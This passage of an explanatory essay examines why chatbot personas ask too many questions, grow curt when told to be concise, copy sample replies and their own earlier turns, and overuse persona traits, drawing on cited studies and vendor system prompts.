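The models obtained the answer in more than 80 per cent of chats, but at least 78 per cent of their chats contained an abrupt utterance. The standard is strict, because one abrupt utterance in eight is enough to fail a chat. GPT-4o passed in about 22 per cent of chats, which is the rate expected if each utterance independently had a 17 per cent chance of seeming abrupt (0.83⁸). For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the same calculation gives a chance of about 30 per cent per utterance.

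People did no better than GPT-4o, so much of the abruptness comes from the task. Anyone who has to steer a chat from fishing to headphones within eight turns will probably be clumsy at some point. These figures are weak evidence of a fault specific to language models, although two of the three models were abrupt more often than people.

One type of abrupt utterance does appear to come from the standing instruction. In some chats, the model kept pursuing the question after the user had answered it. The instruction to find out was still in the prompt, and the model kept following it. When Sato and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether each of the 200 chats revealed the user's answer, it agreed with the human evaluators 88 per cent of the time. So the model could usually recognize that the user had answered if the prompt asked it to check.

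Their remedy was to run that check after every user message and remove the instruction from the prompt once the answer was known. In a fixed system prompt, the instruction would have stayed in force. The fault was that the model obeyed an instruction that no longer applied, and the developer can correct this without changing the model.

Abruptness itself was harder to fix by asking. When the researchers had GPT-4o rate utterances for abruptness, it identified only 26.5 per cent of those that people found abrupt. After they fine-tuned it on about half of the chats, it identified 87.4 per cent. Without fine-tuning, therefore, the model could not reliably check whether its own replies followed the request "Don't be abrupt". It could much more easily check whether it had obtained an answer.

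### How often models ask

How often a chatbot asks questions varies widely with the task. In the emotional-support conversations, models that had no request for initiative asked fewer questions than people did. The interviewing bot asked at least one question in 54 per cent of its turns. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) studied a chatbot that tried to persuade people of a view. On average, 91.9 per cent of its replies in a conversation contained a question mark, though some of these were rhetorical questions, which make a point and don't really invite an answer.

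The same persuasion bot asked questions much less often in another condition, where it adapted its replies to physiological readings from the user. The share of replies with a question mark fell to 67.9 per cent, while their length did not change reliably. A model's high rate of questions is evidently not fixed. But the two conditions differed in whether the bot used physiological readings, not in whether it was asked to be proactive, so the comparison can't show what such a request does.

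Nobody seems to have published a direct test that counts one chatbot's questions with and without the instruction "be proactive". *Towards Proactive Information Probing* (2026) comes fairly close by comparing a customer-service bot given an ordinary role-play prompt with versions explicitly told to probe for information. However, the researchers scored how often each bot collected the information and how many turns it took, and a bot could improve both scores by asking one well-chosen question. The example at the centre of the Alibaba claim is therefore supported by a plausible mechanism and a good deal of evidence from related tasks, but apparently not by any direct measurement.

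### What vendors write about questions

The prompts that companies write for their own products are indirect evidence that their models ask too many questions, since a company would otherwise have little reason to limit them. Anthropic publishes the system prompts of its Claude apps. In the prompt for Claude Haiku 4.5, a model from October 2025, Anthropic wrote that Claude "doesn't always ask questions" in general conversation and, when it does, tries not to overwhelm the person with more than one per response.

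Anthropic's *Системные подсказки Claude Fable 5* (June 2026) contains a shorter form of the limit. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (September 2026) omits it, keeping only the remark that Claude doesn't always ask questions and the advice to attempt an ambiguous request before seeking clarification. The November version of Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) includes the limit, along with a request for genuine curiosity and "specific and relevant questions".

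Anthropic may delete such rules because a new model no longer needs them. Simon Willison, a programmer who compares successive versions of these prompts, presumed so in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7* (2026), after Anthropic dropped some style rules, including one against the word "genuinely". That rule is back in the prompts for Fable 5.1 and Opus 5, so a deletion may not mean that a problem has gone for good. Anthropic may have removed the limit on questions because Fable 5.1 asks fewer of them, or because the company no longer minds them.

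The Opus 4.7 prompt also covers when Claude should ask questions. Anthropic wrote that when a request leaves out minor details, the person typically wants a reasonable attempt, "not to be interviewed first". If users indicate that they are ready to stop, Claude should not try to get another message from them. Unlike "be proactive", both rules describe a situation that the model can recognise in the conversation.

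However, a limit of one question per response would not change Dana's replies about the swim, since each of the four already contains exactly one question. The limit prevents several questions in one reply, as in the interview study, but allows a question in every reply. Only the words "doesn't always ask questions" address how often replies should contain a question, and they are nearly as vague as the request for initiative.

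A rule can also lose its effect even though the model rereads it before each reply. Anthropic warned in the Haiku 4.5 prompt that "Claude may forget its instructions over long conversations" and described reminders that its software may add to the end of the user's message. The Opus 5 prompt still provides for such reminders. A standing request can therefore have too much effect in one respect and too little in another, even in the same conversation.

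OpenAI's *Realtime Prompting Guide* (2026) gives advice about the word "proactive", though for a different problem. The guide is for developers of voice agents that can call tools, meaning they can use other software, for example to look up an account. Such an agent may irritate callers by asking permission before every obvious step, so the guide suggests telling it not to ask for confirmation and adding "Be proactive". If the agent then calls tools too hastily, it recommends replacing "proactive" with gentler wording.

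In that prompt, being proactive means asking fewer questions. The agent has tools and the surrounding lines are about using them, so it shows initiative by acting. A companion character has no tools, and asking a question is the closest it can come to acting. The same word can therefore raise or lower the rate of questions depending on the rest of the prompt, which is good reason to think that vagueness causes much of the problem.

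The excessive tool calls are closer to excess obedience, since the model apparently responds to the strength of the word. But OpenAI bases its tip on experience with its own model and gives no figures. It is an open question whether a softer word would also make a chatty character ask fewer questions.

### What a request for brevity takes away

The evidence on brevity is much better. In *A Concise Agent is Less Expert*, Cho, Yuan and colleagues (2026) first surveyed 127 papers on conversational agents to see which style words researchers put in their prompts. Of the 342 agents in those papers, 52 per cent used just one style word. "Concise" was among the four most frequent, with "helpful", "empathetic" and "friendly". A bare "be concise" is therefore close to what many prompts contain.

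The researchers chose 12 traits from the survey: concise, expert, helpful, empathetic, friendly, detailed, engaging, curious, polite, impartial, outgoing and efficient. They took the opening messages of 200 conversations, half from a collection of real requests to chatbots and half from a collection of everyday dialogues. GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3 8B replied to these messages, following a prompt that named the topic and included one style request, such as "Please be concise in your response." The researchers collected five replies for every opening and trait, and added a neutral reply without a style request. The dataset, CASSE, contains 12,200 messages.

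Qwen3-8B was also the judge. For each of the 12 traits, it compared a styled reply with the neutral one and picked the reply that showed the trait more strongly. The win rate is the percentage of comparisons the styled reply won, so 50 per cent means the request made no difference.

When the prompt asked for concise replies, the judge rated them more expert than neutral replies only 25.6 per cent of the time and more helpful only 23.2 per cent of the time. Asking for "efficient" replies also made them shorter but reduced helpfulness less, with a win rate of 33.8 per cent. The effects were often asymmetric. Asking for expertise made replies seem more efficient (66.0 per cent), but asking for efficiency made them seem less expert.

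Asking Llama 3 to be curious in everyday conversation also made its replies less empathetic than the neutral ones, according to the judge. This resembles Dana's failure to respond to the divorce, although the paper doesn't report whether the curious replies contained more questions. CASSE could help test this because it includes "curious" and "engaging" replies alongside neutral ones. Counting question marks would show whether such requests lead to more questions in a first reply.

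Part of the loss of expertise may come from the judge. Longer replies generally did better on social traits such as friendliness and empathy, and a judge asked which of two replies is more expert may favour the one with more content. No people rated the replies. The study also covers only the first reply, so it can't show whether a model stays curt when the conversation turns serious, which is Wei and colleagues' complaint. The effects also depended on the model. They were weak for GPT-5-mini on task requests but strong for Qwen3-8B on both kinds of conversation.

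Cho and colleagues tried the obvious fix, asking for both traits, on five pairs with the two smaller models. They also tried activation steering, which adds a pattern associated with the missing trait to the model's internal activity as it writes.

| Requested trait / trait that fell | Request for the first alone | Request for both | First requested, second steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise / expert | 81 / 28 | 48 / 71 | 37 / 66 |
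| Efficient / helpful | 53 / 29 | 39 / 95 | 32 / 94 |
| Curious / empathetic | 82 / 44 | 93 / 88 | 94 / 82 |
| Engaging / impartial | 98 / 30 | 99 / 48 | 95 / 47 |
| Polite / efficient | 70 / 44 | 98 / 64 | 96 / 46 |

*Win rates in per cent against the neutral reply, from Cho and colleagues. The first number in each cell is for the requested trait, the second for the trait that fell.*

Asking for a concise and expert reply restored expertise but not brevity. The win rate for conciseness dropped from 81 to 48 per cent, which is no more concise than a neutral reply. A request for expertise alone had given almost identical scores (48 for concise, 71 for expert), so adding "concise" to a prompt that already included "expert" changed practically nothing. Reversing the order of the two words did not remove the conflict.

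The researchers conclude that style traits are "deeply entangled", but their table supports this more strongly for brevity than for other traits. A polite and efficient reply scored higher on both traits than one that was only polite. A curious and empathetic reply also gained on both, so adding a second adjective fixed the problem in that case. The requested trait's score fell substantially only for "concise" and "efficient", where the other trait needs more words.

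A model told only to be concise is therefore obeying. The problem is that a single adjective doesn't specify what the short reply must keep. Given two adjectives, the model in effect drops one, which fails to follow that word but is predictable when the prompt sets no priority. A more specific request, such as "answer in two sentences and include the reason", might work better than either adjective, but the study did not test one.

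Asking for brevity does not have to make answers worse. *Brevity is the soul of sustainability* (2025) found that simple instructions to be brief shortened answers considerably while preserving their quality, as measured by overlap with reference answers. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) ran the same task ten times per model and sorted the runs by reply length. On five of the six tasks, performance fell as replies grew longer. This is only a correlation, because the models were not told to vary their length, and the tasks had definite solutions. In a personal conversation, a short reply to someone who mentions their divorce can contain all the information they need and still be a poor response.

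Models also differ in how much they shorten their replies. In *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026), the same instruction cut large models' median answer from 197 tokens to 78 (60 per cent), while small models' answers shrank by only 15 per cent. The paper attributes the difference to larger models being more sensitive to instructions. A developer who adjusts "be brief" to suit a small model may therefore find that the same prompt makes the character curt on a larger one.

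### Fixed lengths and competing rules

Giving a number avoids some of this uncertainty because it specifies how short "concise" is. The sample prompts in OpenAI's guide set the length of a voice agent's replies at "2–3 sentences per turn". This is sensible for speech, since a caller can't skim, and anyone can check whether a reply complies.

A standing request for brevity reduces variety by fixing the length of every reply. In ordinary talk, someone may answer one message with a single word and the next with a long story, and much of the difference depends on what the other person has just said. Under a fixed rule, a remark about the weather and a remark about a divorce get replies of about the same length. The more reliably a model follows the rule, the less its replies vary.

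A fixed length also combines badly with a request for initiative. If Dana must be friendly and proactive in two sentences, the simplest reply is a warm exclamation followed by a question, as in "Brr! Do you go there often?" All four of her replies in the original exchange have this form, which makes her sound like a questionnaire. Each rule is reasonable by itself, but together they leave little room for other kinds of reply.

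Anthropic's prompts mostly tie reply length to the situation. In the Haiku 4.5 prompt, Anthropic asks for concise answers to very simple questions and thorough answers to complex or open-ended ones. In the Fable 5.1 prompt, it writes that replies in typical conversation "can be short", which permits brevity but doesn't require it. Under the Opus 5 prompt, if a user asks for a one-word answer on a contested issue, Claude may decline to give one and explain why. These rules require judgment from the model, so they are harder to check than a fixed sentence count, but following them fully would not make replies uniform.

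A style request elsewhere in the prompt can also make a model less likely to follow a numerical limit. Doan and colleagues measured this while giving assistants distinct presentation styles, such as relaxed prose, snappy bullet points or headed sections with numbered steps. They used 200 single-turn conversations whose system prompt already contained a checkable constraint: at most three sentences, fewer than 80 words, a numbered list, or no Markdown (the symbols that create headings and bold type). Without an added style, 86 per cent of the replies met the constraint. Adding the style below the original system prompt reduced compliance to 58 per cent. When the researchers put the original prompt last and marked it as an explicit override, compliance rose only to 66 per cent.

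Some of these conflicts were built in, since a style that calls for headed sections can hardly fit into three sentences without Markdown. But the prompt specified which rule took priority, and in about a third of cases the reply still broke the constraint. The model failed to obey the limit because it was also following the style. An overall score for instruction-following would hide this, since the outcome depends on which of the two standing rules the model prioritises.

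Limits in the user's messages held up much better than those in the system prompt. In a separate test on 1,000 conversations, assistants without an added style met 86.1 per cent of the format and length requests that users made in later turns, and those with one met 86.4 per cent. The style instructions explicitly gave such requests priority, and a request in the latest message applies to the reply the model is about to write. Either could explain why these limits held up better. Doan and colleagues found no wording that worked well enough for constraints in the system prompt, and they added no style to conversations that had their own system prompt.

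## Examples and earlier turns as patterns to copy

A system prompt usually contains sample replies as well as requests, and a model can copy patterns from those samples and from its own earlier replies in the conversation. If a persona's sample replies or first three real replies all end in questions, the next reply probably will too, whether or not the prompt mentions initiative.

### How a model copies from its context

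Nearly all current language models are transformers, a kind of neural network that contains many small units called attention heads. Each head picks out earlier tokens in the text and passes on information from them to help predict the next token. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes induction heads, which copy earlier text. Suppose a text contains "The cat sat on the mat" and later the words "The cat" again. An induction head finds the earlier "cat", picks up the token that followed it, and makes "sat" more likely to come next. The same step then makes "on" more likely, followed by each remaining word in the phrase. Because the head relies on the text in the prompt, it can copy a phrase that never appeared in the training data.

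Models learn to copy during pretraining because names, technical terms and stock phrases tend to recur within a document, so copying improves predictions. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) measures this repetition by its frequency (how often a token repeats an earlier one) and its reliability (how often the token after a repeat is also the same as before). Copying helps most when both are high. In a ten-token text with four repeats, two of which continue as they did the first time, the frequency is 0.4 and the reliability is 0.5.

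Induction heads are only part of what makes a model copy. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) found them in all eight small models it examined, and switching off the strongest one made a model worse at continuing repeated text. But switching off a different component in the same layer did about as much damage or more. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) cites an experiment in which Bansal and colleagues removed heads one by one, starting with those that seemed to copy least. Copying declined almost steadily from the start, which suggests that nearly all heads contribute. A developer therefore can't stop a chatbot repeating itself by switching off one part of the model.

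In *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026), ordinary models with 1.7 billion parameters copied a random sequence less accurately the further back it appeared in the context. If conversation works the same way, a model's latest replies should influence its wording more than sample replies at the top of a long prompt.

Models can copy the meaning of a text as well as its exact wording. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found that some attention heads copy individual tokens while others copy whole words as units of meaning. When they disabled the token-copying heads, models paraphrased text they would otherwise have copied exactly. So a model can copy both the wording and the content of a sample reply, and a rule against repeating phrases may stop it from copying only the wording.

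### What a handful of examples conveys

Suppose Dana's developer wants to show dry humour and writes the sample reply "Ha, rather you than me. Was it freezing?" This reply is dry, but it is also two sentences long, opens with an interjection and ends with a question. Nothing in the text marks the humour as the part to imitate.

With only a few examples, some of these accidental features will be the same in all of them. Suppose a reply has 20 yes-or-no features, such as whether it ends with a question, each equally likely to be present or absent. Three examples have a 1/4 chance of matching on any one feature, so on average they will match on five of the 20 by chance. With six examples, the average falls to about 0.6. A model that treats every shared feature as intended could therefore learn five unwanted habits from three well-written replies.

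In its prompting guide for GPT-4.1, a model family from 2025, OpenAI warns developers that models given sample phrases "can use those quotes verbatim and start to sound repetitive". It adds that the problem is not unique to GPT-4.1. The guide includes a prompt for a fictional phone company with a rule never to repeat a sample phrase within a conversation. The prompt supplies three phrases for announcing a look-up, so a model that obeys the rule has to write its own from the fourth look-up on. Because the rule applies only within a conversation, different customers can still hear the same three phrases.

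The same prompt contains a sample exchange about family phone plans, and OpenAI prints GPT-4.1's reply to a customer who asked about service in France. The reply has the same parts in the same order as the sample, with a fixed greeting, a sentence beginning "You'd like to know", and a promise to check that ends with "one moment, please". The prompt's rules require a greeting, a restatement of the request and a message before any look-up, but the words "You'd like to know" appear only in the sample exchange, so the model copied that phrase from the sample.

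OpenAI gives a similar warning in its guide for voice agents, where it calls sample phrases "anchor examples". The model follows them closely and may overuse them until it sounds robotic, so OpenAI suggests adding a rule to vary its responses. In OpenAI's demonstration, the model keeps confirming with "Got it", but the accompanying prompt contains no sample phrases, so the habit probably came from the model's training or its own earlier replies.

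Wei and colleagues report the same problem with background stories. When developers put a character's life story or many sample dialogues into the prompt, the character keeps using the same expressions and mentioning the same facts. If Dana's prompt says that she once drove a van across Portugal, that fact is part of the model's input for every reply, though it may suit only one in fifty. Wei and colleagues' own system stores such material outside the prompt and retrieves relevant pieces when needed, but people who rated its conversations still complained of repetitive phrases and too many emojis. So stored examples and stories can't be the only cause, although the system still included recent dialogue in its prompts.

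Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reports that giving its newest models examples of how to use tools "actually constrains them to a certain exploration space". The remark concerns Claude Code, Anthropic's programming product. Anthropic recommends designing clearer tools instead. For instance, a to-do list whose items can be "pending", "in progress" or "completed" already shows the model how to use it. Anthropic cut more than 80 per cent of Claude Code's system prompt for these models with no measurable loss on its coding tests. But it cut many rules along with the examples, so the tests do not isolate the effect of removing examples.

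By contrast, Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, which covers models up to Claude Fable 5.2, still describes examples as one of the most reliable ways to steer format, tone and structure. It advises developers to vary them enough that Claude "doesn't pick up unintended patterns". It also says that the prompt's style may carry over to the replies, so removing Markdown from the prompt can reduce Markdown in the replies.

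The two pieces of advice are compatible, because a narrower range of behaviour is useful for some purposes and harmful for others. An agent that has to work out how to complete a programming task may need options that the examples leave out, but a character's tone should stay within a narrow range. Dana's developer wants her dryness to stay the same while her conversational moves vary. Three sample replies could all be dry, with one asking a question, one giving an opinion and one accepting what the user said.

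### How well tuned models adapt to examples

Models copy examples readily, but Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) found in *Spectrum Tuning* that post-training often makes them worse at adapting to examples. They studied "in-context steerability", which means using new information in the prompt to change the probabilities of different outputs. A model needs this to write an email in a particular person's style, but not to do a sum, because it can already do sums and the examples only show which task to perform.

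The researchers collected more than 90 tasks from over 40 sources. In many of them, the model uses a person's earlier answers to predict what that person will say or choose. The researchers compared base and assistant versions of three models with 8 to 14 billion parameters (Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1). The assistant version was significantly less accurate in 35 of 76 comparisons and more accurate in seven. Two of those seven involved predicting which chatbot replies a person would prefer, which is close to what post-training teaches. But on ordinary tests of ability, the assistant versions did better in 8 of 24 comparisons and worse in two.

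The loss of accuracy was often small, but the models became far too confident. In one task, the model received up to 21 of a person's answers to a survey about values and predicted the next. Gemma's accuracy fell from 42.1 per cent in the base version to 40.4 per cent in the assistant version, which put nearly all its probability on one answer and was usually wrong. Gemma's average loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the person's real answer, rose from 1.50 to 4.10, equivalent to a fall in probability from about 22 per cent to under 2 per cent.

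Sorensen and colleagues suggest three possible causes, which they did not test: expectations too strong for a few examples to override, too much training on tasks with one right answer, and training aimed at particular benchmarks. The first could explain why a model can copy an example too closely yet adapt to it too little. Repeating the words of a sample reply is easier than working out what else the same character might say. A model playing Dana could then use her sample phrases constantly but otherwise sound like an ordinary assistant.

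Examples can also increase variety. In another test, Sorensen and colleagues used 22 tasks with many valid answers that a program could check, and drew 100 outputs for each. With only a description of the task, the assistant versions averaged 11.7 different valid answers. With three examples in place of the description, they averaged 21.5, and with both, 20.7. Two of the three models gave only five or six different answers from the description alone, so the three varied examples probably signaled that other answers were acceptable. These figures measure variety across answers, so they don't show whether sample replies would make Dana more varied from one turn to the next.

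Spectrum Tuning, the researchers' remedy, trains a base model on a short description followed by outputs from a single source, such as one person's answers, in random order. To predict the first output well, the model has to spread its probability over everything that fits the description, and to predict later outputs it has to adjust to the earlier ones. On new tasks, the resulting models usually matched the base models at adapting to examples and sometimes beat them. They averaged 36.7 different valid answers from a description alone and 49.2 with three examples added.

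The same training worked almost as well on the assistant versions, giving 33.4 and 45.2, so ordinary post-training had not destroyed the models' ability to vary their answers. But the new models generally did worse than ordinary assistants on tests of ability, and they often missed specific requirements such as "In five words". They gained variety but followed instructions somewhat less precisely, which is the trade-off Wei and colleagues describe, although here the training changed in many ways at once.

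### When the model's replies become examples

Once a reply is in the conversation history, it affects the next prediction much as a sample reply would. Unlike the samples, which the developer chose, these replies become part of the pattern without anyone checking them.

A simple model from probability theory shows how copying earlier turns can reduce variety. An urn holds two cards, one marked "question" and one marked "remark". For each reply, Dana draws a card at random, writes that kind of reply, and returns the card along with another of the same kind. Her first reply is a question with probability 1/2. After one question, the next reply is a question with probability 2/3, after two, 3/4, and so on. The chance that her first ten replies are all questions is 1/11, or about 9 per cent. If each reply were independently a question with probability 1/2, the chance would be about 0.1 per cent.

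Averaged over many conversations, though, half of Dana's replies are still questions, because a run of ten remarks is as likely as a run of ten questions. Copying makes her continue as she began, but something else has to make questions more likely at the start. Sample replies could do this. Three samples that all end in questions add three "question" cards to the urn, which raises the chance of a question in the first reply to 80 per cent and the chance of ten in a row to 29 per cent. If only one of the three samples ends in a question, the chances are 40 per cent and 1 per cent.

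Sharpening strengthens the loop. Suppose the urn starts with one card of each kind but the model squares the odds at every turn, so that two "question" cards against one "remark" card count as four to one. The chance of ten questions in a row then rises from 9 to about 30 per cent. Real models don't weigh every earlier reply equally, and users' messages also influence the next reply, so these numbers only illustrate how copying and sharpening combine.

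The best evidence that models rely too much on their own replies comes from Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*. They had GPT-5.2 write new replies to the users' messages in 150 real ChatGPT conversations. Claude Haiku 4.5 then looked for errors or habits carried over from earlier replies, and flagged 104 of 729 replies (14.3 per cent), in 59 conversations. In the most common kind of carry-over, the model continued with the content or style of an earlier reply although the user had asked for something else. For example, a smaller model wrote another version of some code when the user had asked it to reflect on the code.

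To test whether the earlier replies caused the problems, the researchers replaced them with unrelated text of the same length and had GPT-5.2 answer again. None of the 96 flagged replies in the three main categories still showed the problem. A few might have improved on a second attempt anyway, but chance is unlikely to explain all 96. The length of the history hadn't changed, so it was evidently not the cause. In one case, GPT-5.2 apologised for the "unrelated garbage text" in its earlier replies, which suggests that it treated any text in the assistant's turns as its own.

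Huang and colleagues also tried replacing each earlier reply with a one-sentence summary. Across four models, this reduced the median length of new replies by about 25 per cent, and the models repeated earlier material less. A judge model often preferred these replies to those written with the full history. These results fit the copying explanation, because a summary keeps the facts but drops the wording. Removing the earlier replies altogether lowered quality somewhat. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* (2026) describes the same problem in tasks that users explain bit by bit. An early misreading stays in the history and continues to mislead the model after the user supplies the missing information.

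These conversations were mostly about work, such as coding, mathematics and business, and more than a third of the users' messages could be answered without any history. But a companion has to remember what it has said. A summary might also preserve the habit that matters most here, which is asking questions. For example, "Dana asked how often the user swims" leaves out Dana's wording but still records that she asked a question.

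### Repeated moves in emotional support

Huang and colleagues looked for errors that carried over, whereas Zhan and colleagues measured repeated conversational moves in supportive dialogue. Stickiness, the measure of this repetition, was about twice as high for three older models as for people. The model conversations contained 1,719 supportive replies and the human conversations 315. The model conversations came from WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT logs, and SENSE-7, a set of supportive dialogues with user ratings.

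To label the tactics, the researchers trained ten small add-ons to Llama 3.1 8B, one for each tactic, on 3,164 sentences that a psychologist had labelled by hand. On new sentences, the add-ons' average F1 score, which combines missed and false detections, was 0.80 out of 1. They detected questions very reliably (0.94) but were much weaker on reappraisal (0.59), which means offering another way to see a situation.

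Measures that compare words detected part of the difference. Consecutive model replies shared 9 to 12 per cent of their word pairs, compared with 2 per cent for people. But these measures miss a move that the model repeats in different words, and BERTScore, which compares meaning, had shown almost no difference.

The researchers then tried to reduce the repetition with a form of reinforcement learning called MINT (Multi-turn Inter-tactic Novelty Training). For each conversation, the model writes eight possible replies, and training makes the ones with higher scores more likely. The score combines a rating of the reply's quality with a measure of how far its tactics differ from those of the previous reply:

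KL(Q_t ‖ P_{t−1}) = Σ_k Q_t(k) log[Q_t(k) / P_{t−1}(k)]

Here Q_t(k) is the share of tactic k in the new reply and P_{t−1}(k) is its share in the previous one. The researchers add 0.1 to every count to avoid dividing by zero. If the previous reply had one sentence of validation and one question, a new reply with the same two tactics scores 0. A two-sentence reply that replaces one of the tactics scores about 0.8, and one that replaces both scores about 1.6.

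They trained two small models, Qwen3 1.7B and 4B, and compared MINT with several alternatives.

| Method | Tactics per reply | Stickiness | Empathy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.97 | 0.27 | 2.90 |
| Plain request for empathy | 4.49 / 4.65 | 0.51 / 0.57 | 3.60 / 3.75 |
| Prompt listing the tactics already used | 3.63 / 4.54 | 0.40 / 0.40 | 3.89 / 3.78 |
| Training on quality alone | 6.43 / 6.58 | 0.65 / 0.67 | 4.42 / 4.62 |
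| Quality and varied tokens | 5.85 / 5.57 | 0.63 / 0.57 | 4.38 / 4.58 |
| Quality and changed tactics (MINT) | 5.04 / 4.67 | 0.51 / 0.42 | 4.54 / 4.67 |

*Where a cell has two numbers, the first is for the 1.7B model and the second for the 4B model. A judge model gave the empathy scores, on a scale from 1 to 5. Figures from Zhan and colleagues.*

MINT had the highest empathy scores. It reduced stickiness by about a quarter in the larger model but did not reduce it in the smaller one. Training on quality alone made both models more repetitive, as the earlier calculation with the bonus would predict when a grader rates each reply separately. Rewarding varied tokens hardly helped. A prompt produced the lowest stickiness among the models in the table, but that method needs a separate program to label the tactics in every earlier reply.

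Much of the variation in stickiness comes from how many tactics each reply contains. If all ten tactics were equally common and each reply were independent of the last, stickiness would equal the number of tactics per reply divided by ten. This formula gives 0.64 and 0.66 for training on quality alone, almost exactly the measured values. It gives 0.45 and 0.47 for the plain request and 0.20 for people. These models repeat tactics largely because they use four to six in every reply, while people use about two. Only MINT and the prompt listing past tactics, both with the 4B model, brought stickiness below this baseline.

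This test also provides little evidence about the loop in which replies become examples. People wrote the conversation histories, so they contained none of the models' own replies. The untrained models still had a stickiness above 0.5, about the same as the older models, whose histories did include their own replies. A model can be repetitive without copying itself, by answering each message in its usual way. In the real conversations, the three older models were more likely to use a tactic if they had just used it, as copying would predict, but a user who asks for advice twice in a row would produce the same pattern.

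The empathy scores also call for caution. The judge scored the human replies lower than any model's replies in the table. The human replies averaged 21 words, while the highest-scoring replies ran to about 170. Part of the score rates how far a reply encourages the user to say more. On this measure, MINT raised the models from about 1.6 to above 4.8 out of 5, while people scored 1.62. An average that high means nearly every reply invited the user to continue, which is the same fault as Dana's. MINT also compares each reply only with the one before, so a model could earn a high reward by alternating between two sets of tactics. No one has yet tested MINT in live conversation, partly because that would mean asking people to share painful experiences with an experimental system.

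### Two models talking to each other

Copying should be easier to see when two models talk to each other, because no person is there to change the subject. In *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact*, Maiti, Nimmagadda and colleagues (2025) had two base models, Mistral Nemo and Llama 2 13B, continue each other's text for 25 turns each, starting from a sentence taken from a source such as a novel or a news article. The models fell into a repetitive loop in 35 of 50 runs. One run began with railway stations at night, moved on to coffee shops and ended in a list of sentences such as "I like to go to the local library."

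Neither model had a system prompt or any assistant training, so repetition can develop without them. But the set-up made loops unusually likely. Each output was limited to 50 tokens, and each model's context contained only the other's latest output. Once that output repeated a single sentence pattern, the model had nothing else to continue. The temperature of 0.7 also favoured likely tokens. And as base models, they only continued text, with no indication that it was a conversation.

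Assistant models with the full history looped far less often. In *LLMs syntactically adapt their language use to their conversational partner* (Kandra, Demberg and Koller, 2025), GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B each played 17 characters with different ways of speaking, who talked in pairs about what makes a good day. Each model produced 136 conversations, of which 12 ended in repeating patterns with GPT-4o and one with Llama. In a further 520 conversations between one pair of characters, the numbers were 14 and 7. The two studies differ in too many ways to show what made loops rarer, but a rate of 70 per cent is not typical of chatbots.

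Kandra and colleagues mainly studied a milder form of copying. They left out the looping conversations and counted how often a speaker in the second half used a sentence structure that the other speaker had used in the first half. This happened more often within a conversation than between unrelated conversations. The effect for GPT-4o was close to the one they found in 650 human telephone calls, so some copying is part of natural conversation.

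When two models talk to each other, however, this adaptation is a problem for anyone who wants distinct characters. The researchers gave the speakers different styles, but the pair they followed closely grew steadily more alike during the conversation, although their prompts had not changed.

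## Persona prompts and the pull back to the assistant

Kandra and colleagues' characters grew more alike as they talked, so a persona prompt evidently doesn't keep a character's way of talking the same for a whole conversation.

A language model learns from text by many kinds of people, so one way to picture it is as a mixture of possible speakers. With D for the prompt, C for the conversation so far and k for a speaker, the probability of a reply y is

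p(y | D, C) = Σ_k p(k | D, C) × p(y | k, C)

Dana's persona prompt raises p(k | D, C) for speakers who resemble her and lowers it for the others, including the polite assistant that post-training made the default. Although a model contains no actual list of speakers, imagining one helps to distinguish two opposite failures. In one, the model overplays the persona. Its version of Dana, p(y | k, C), consists of the few traits in the prompt, so they appear in every reply. In the other, the persona fades because p(k | D, C) shifts back towards the assistant as the conversation grows.

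### Overplayed traits

Dana's prompt puts her in a garden centre, and she may bring up gardening whatever the user says. If a user mentions a swim, she may reply that she has spent the day up to her elbows in compost. If a user mentions a divorce, she may reply that roses also need cutting back. Such remarks might be charming once but tiresome when repeated.

*Controlling and Assessing Appropriate Persona Use in LLM-based Dialogue Generation* (Shin, Lee and Lim, 2026) tested whether models can leave irrelevant traits out. Four models, including Llama 3.1 and GPT-4.1, replied to messages on topics unrelated to any of the character's traits. For personas made of short facts, the average overuse score rose from 0.60 with no persona in the prompt to 0.82 with one unrelated trait and 0.90 with the whole persona. For longer descriptions, it rose from 0.34 to 0.53 to 0.62. A model that used traits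 selectively would have replied in much the same way each time. The score is well above zero even with no persona, so it must also reflect something besides the listed traits, which makes the increases more informative than the levels.

Shin and colleagues suggest that training rewards models for satisfying every condition in a prompt, so a model treats a trait as an instruction to carry out instead of as information to use where it fits. They did not test this explanation. If it is right, Wei and colleagues' claim also applies to sentences that aren't requests. For example, "You work in a garden centre" is a fact about Dana, and a model that acts on it in every reply is following the prompt too closely.

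Changing the prompt helped little. With Llama 3.1 and the short personas, asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered the overuse score from 0.92 to 0.87, and having the model revise its own reply lowered it to 0.91. Changing the model's internal activity helped more, lowering the score to 0.74. The researchers measured how this activity differed when the model was given the whole persona and when it was given only the relevant traits, then subtracted the average difference while the model generated its reply. Most developers can't alter a commercial model this way, but they can have a program select the traits to send. When a message touched on a trait, sending only the matching traits gave an average score of 0.75, compared with 0.86 for the whole persona.

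Common measures of persona consistency don't detect this overuse. On the unrelated messages, one such measure rose from 0.11 without a persona to 0.92 with the full one, so the highest score coincided with the most overuse. A developer who adjusted Dana's prompt to raise that score would make Dana mention compost more often.

Some recurring phrases don't come from the persona, though. *PersonaArena* (2026) describes a character, Henry, who keeps repeating the phrases "calibrated rhythm" and "shared timeline" in a literary tone that doesn't suit his practical persona. It also finds that weaker models, such as Qwen3-1.7B, often fall into repetition and formulaic phrasing, which is hard to attribute to following instructions too well.

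### Fading over a long conversation

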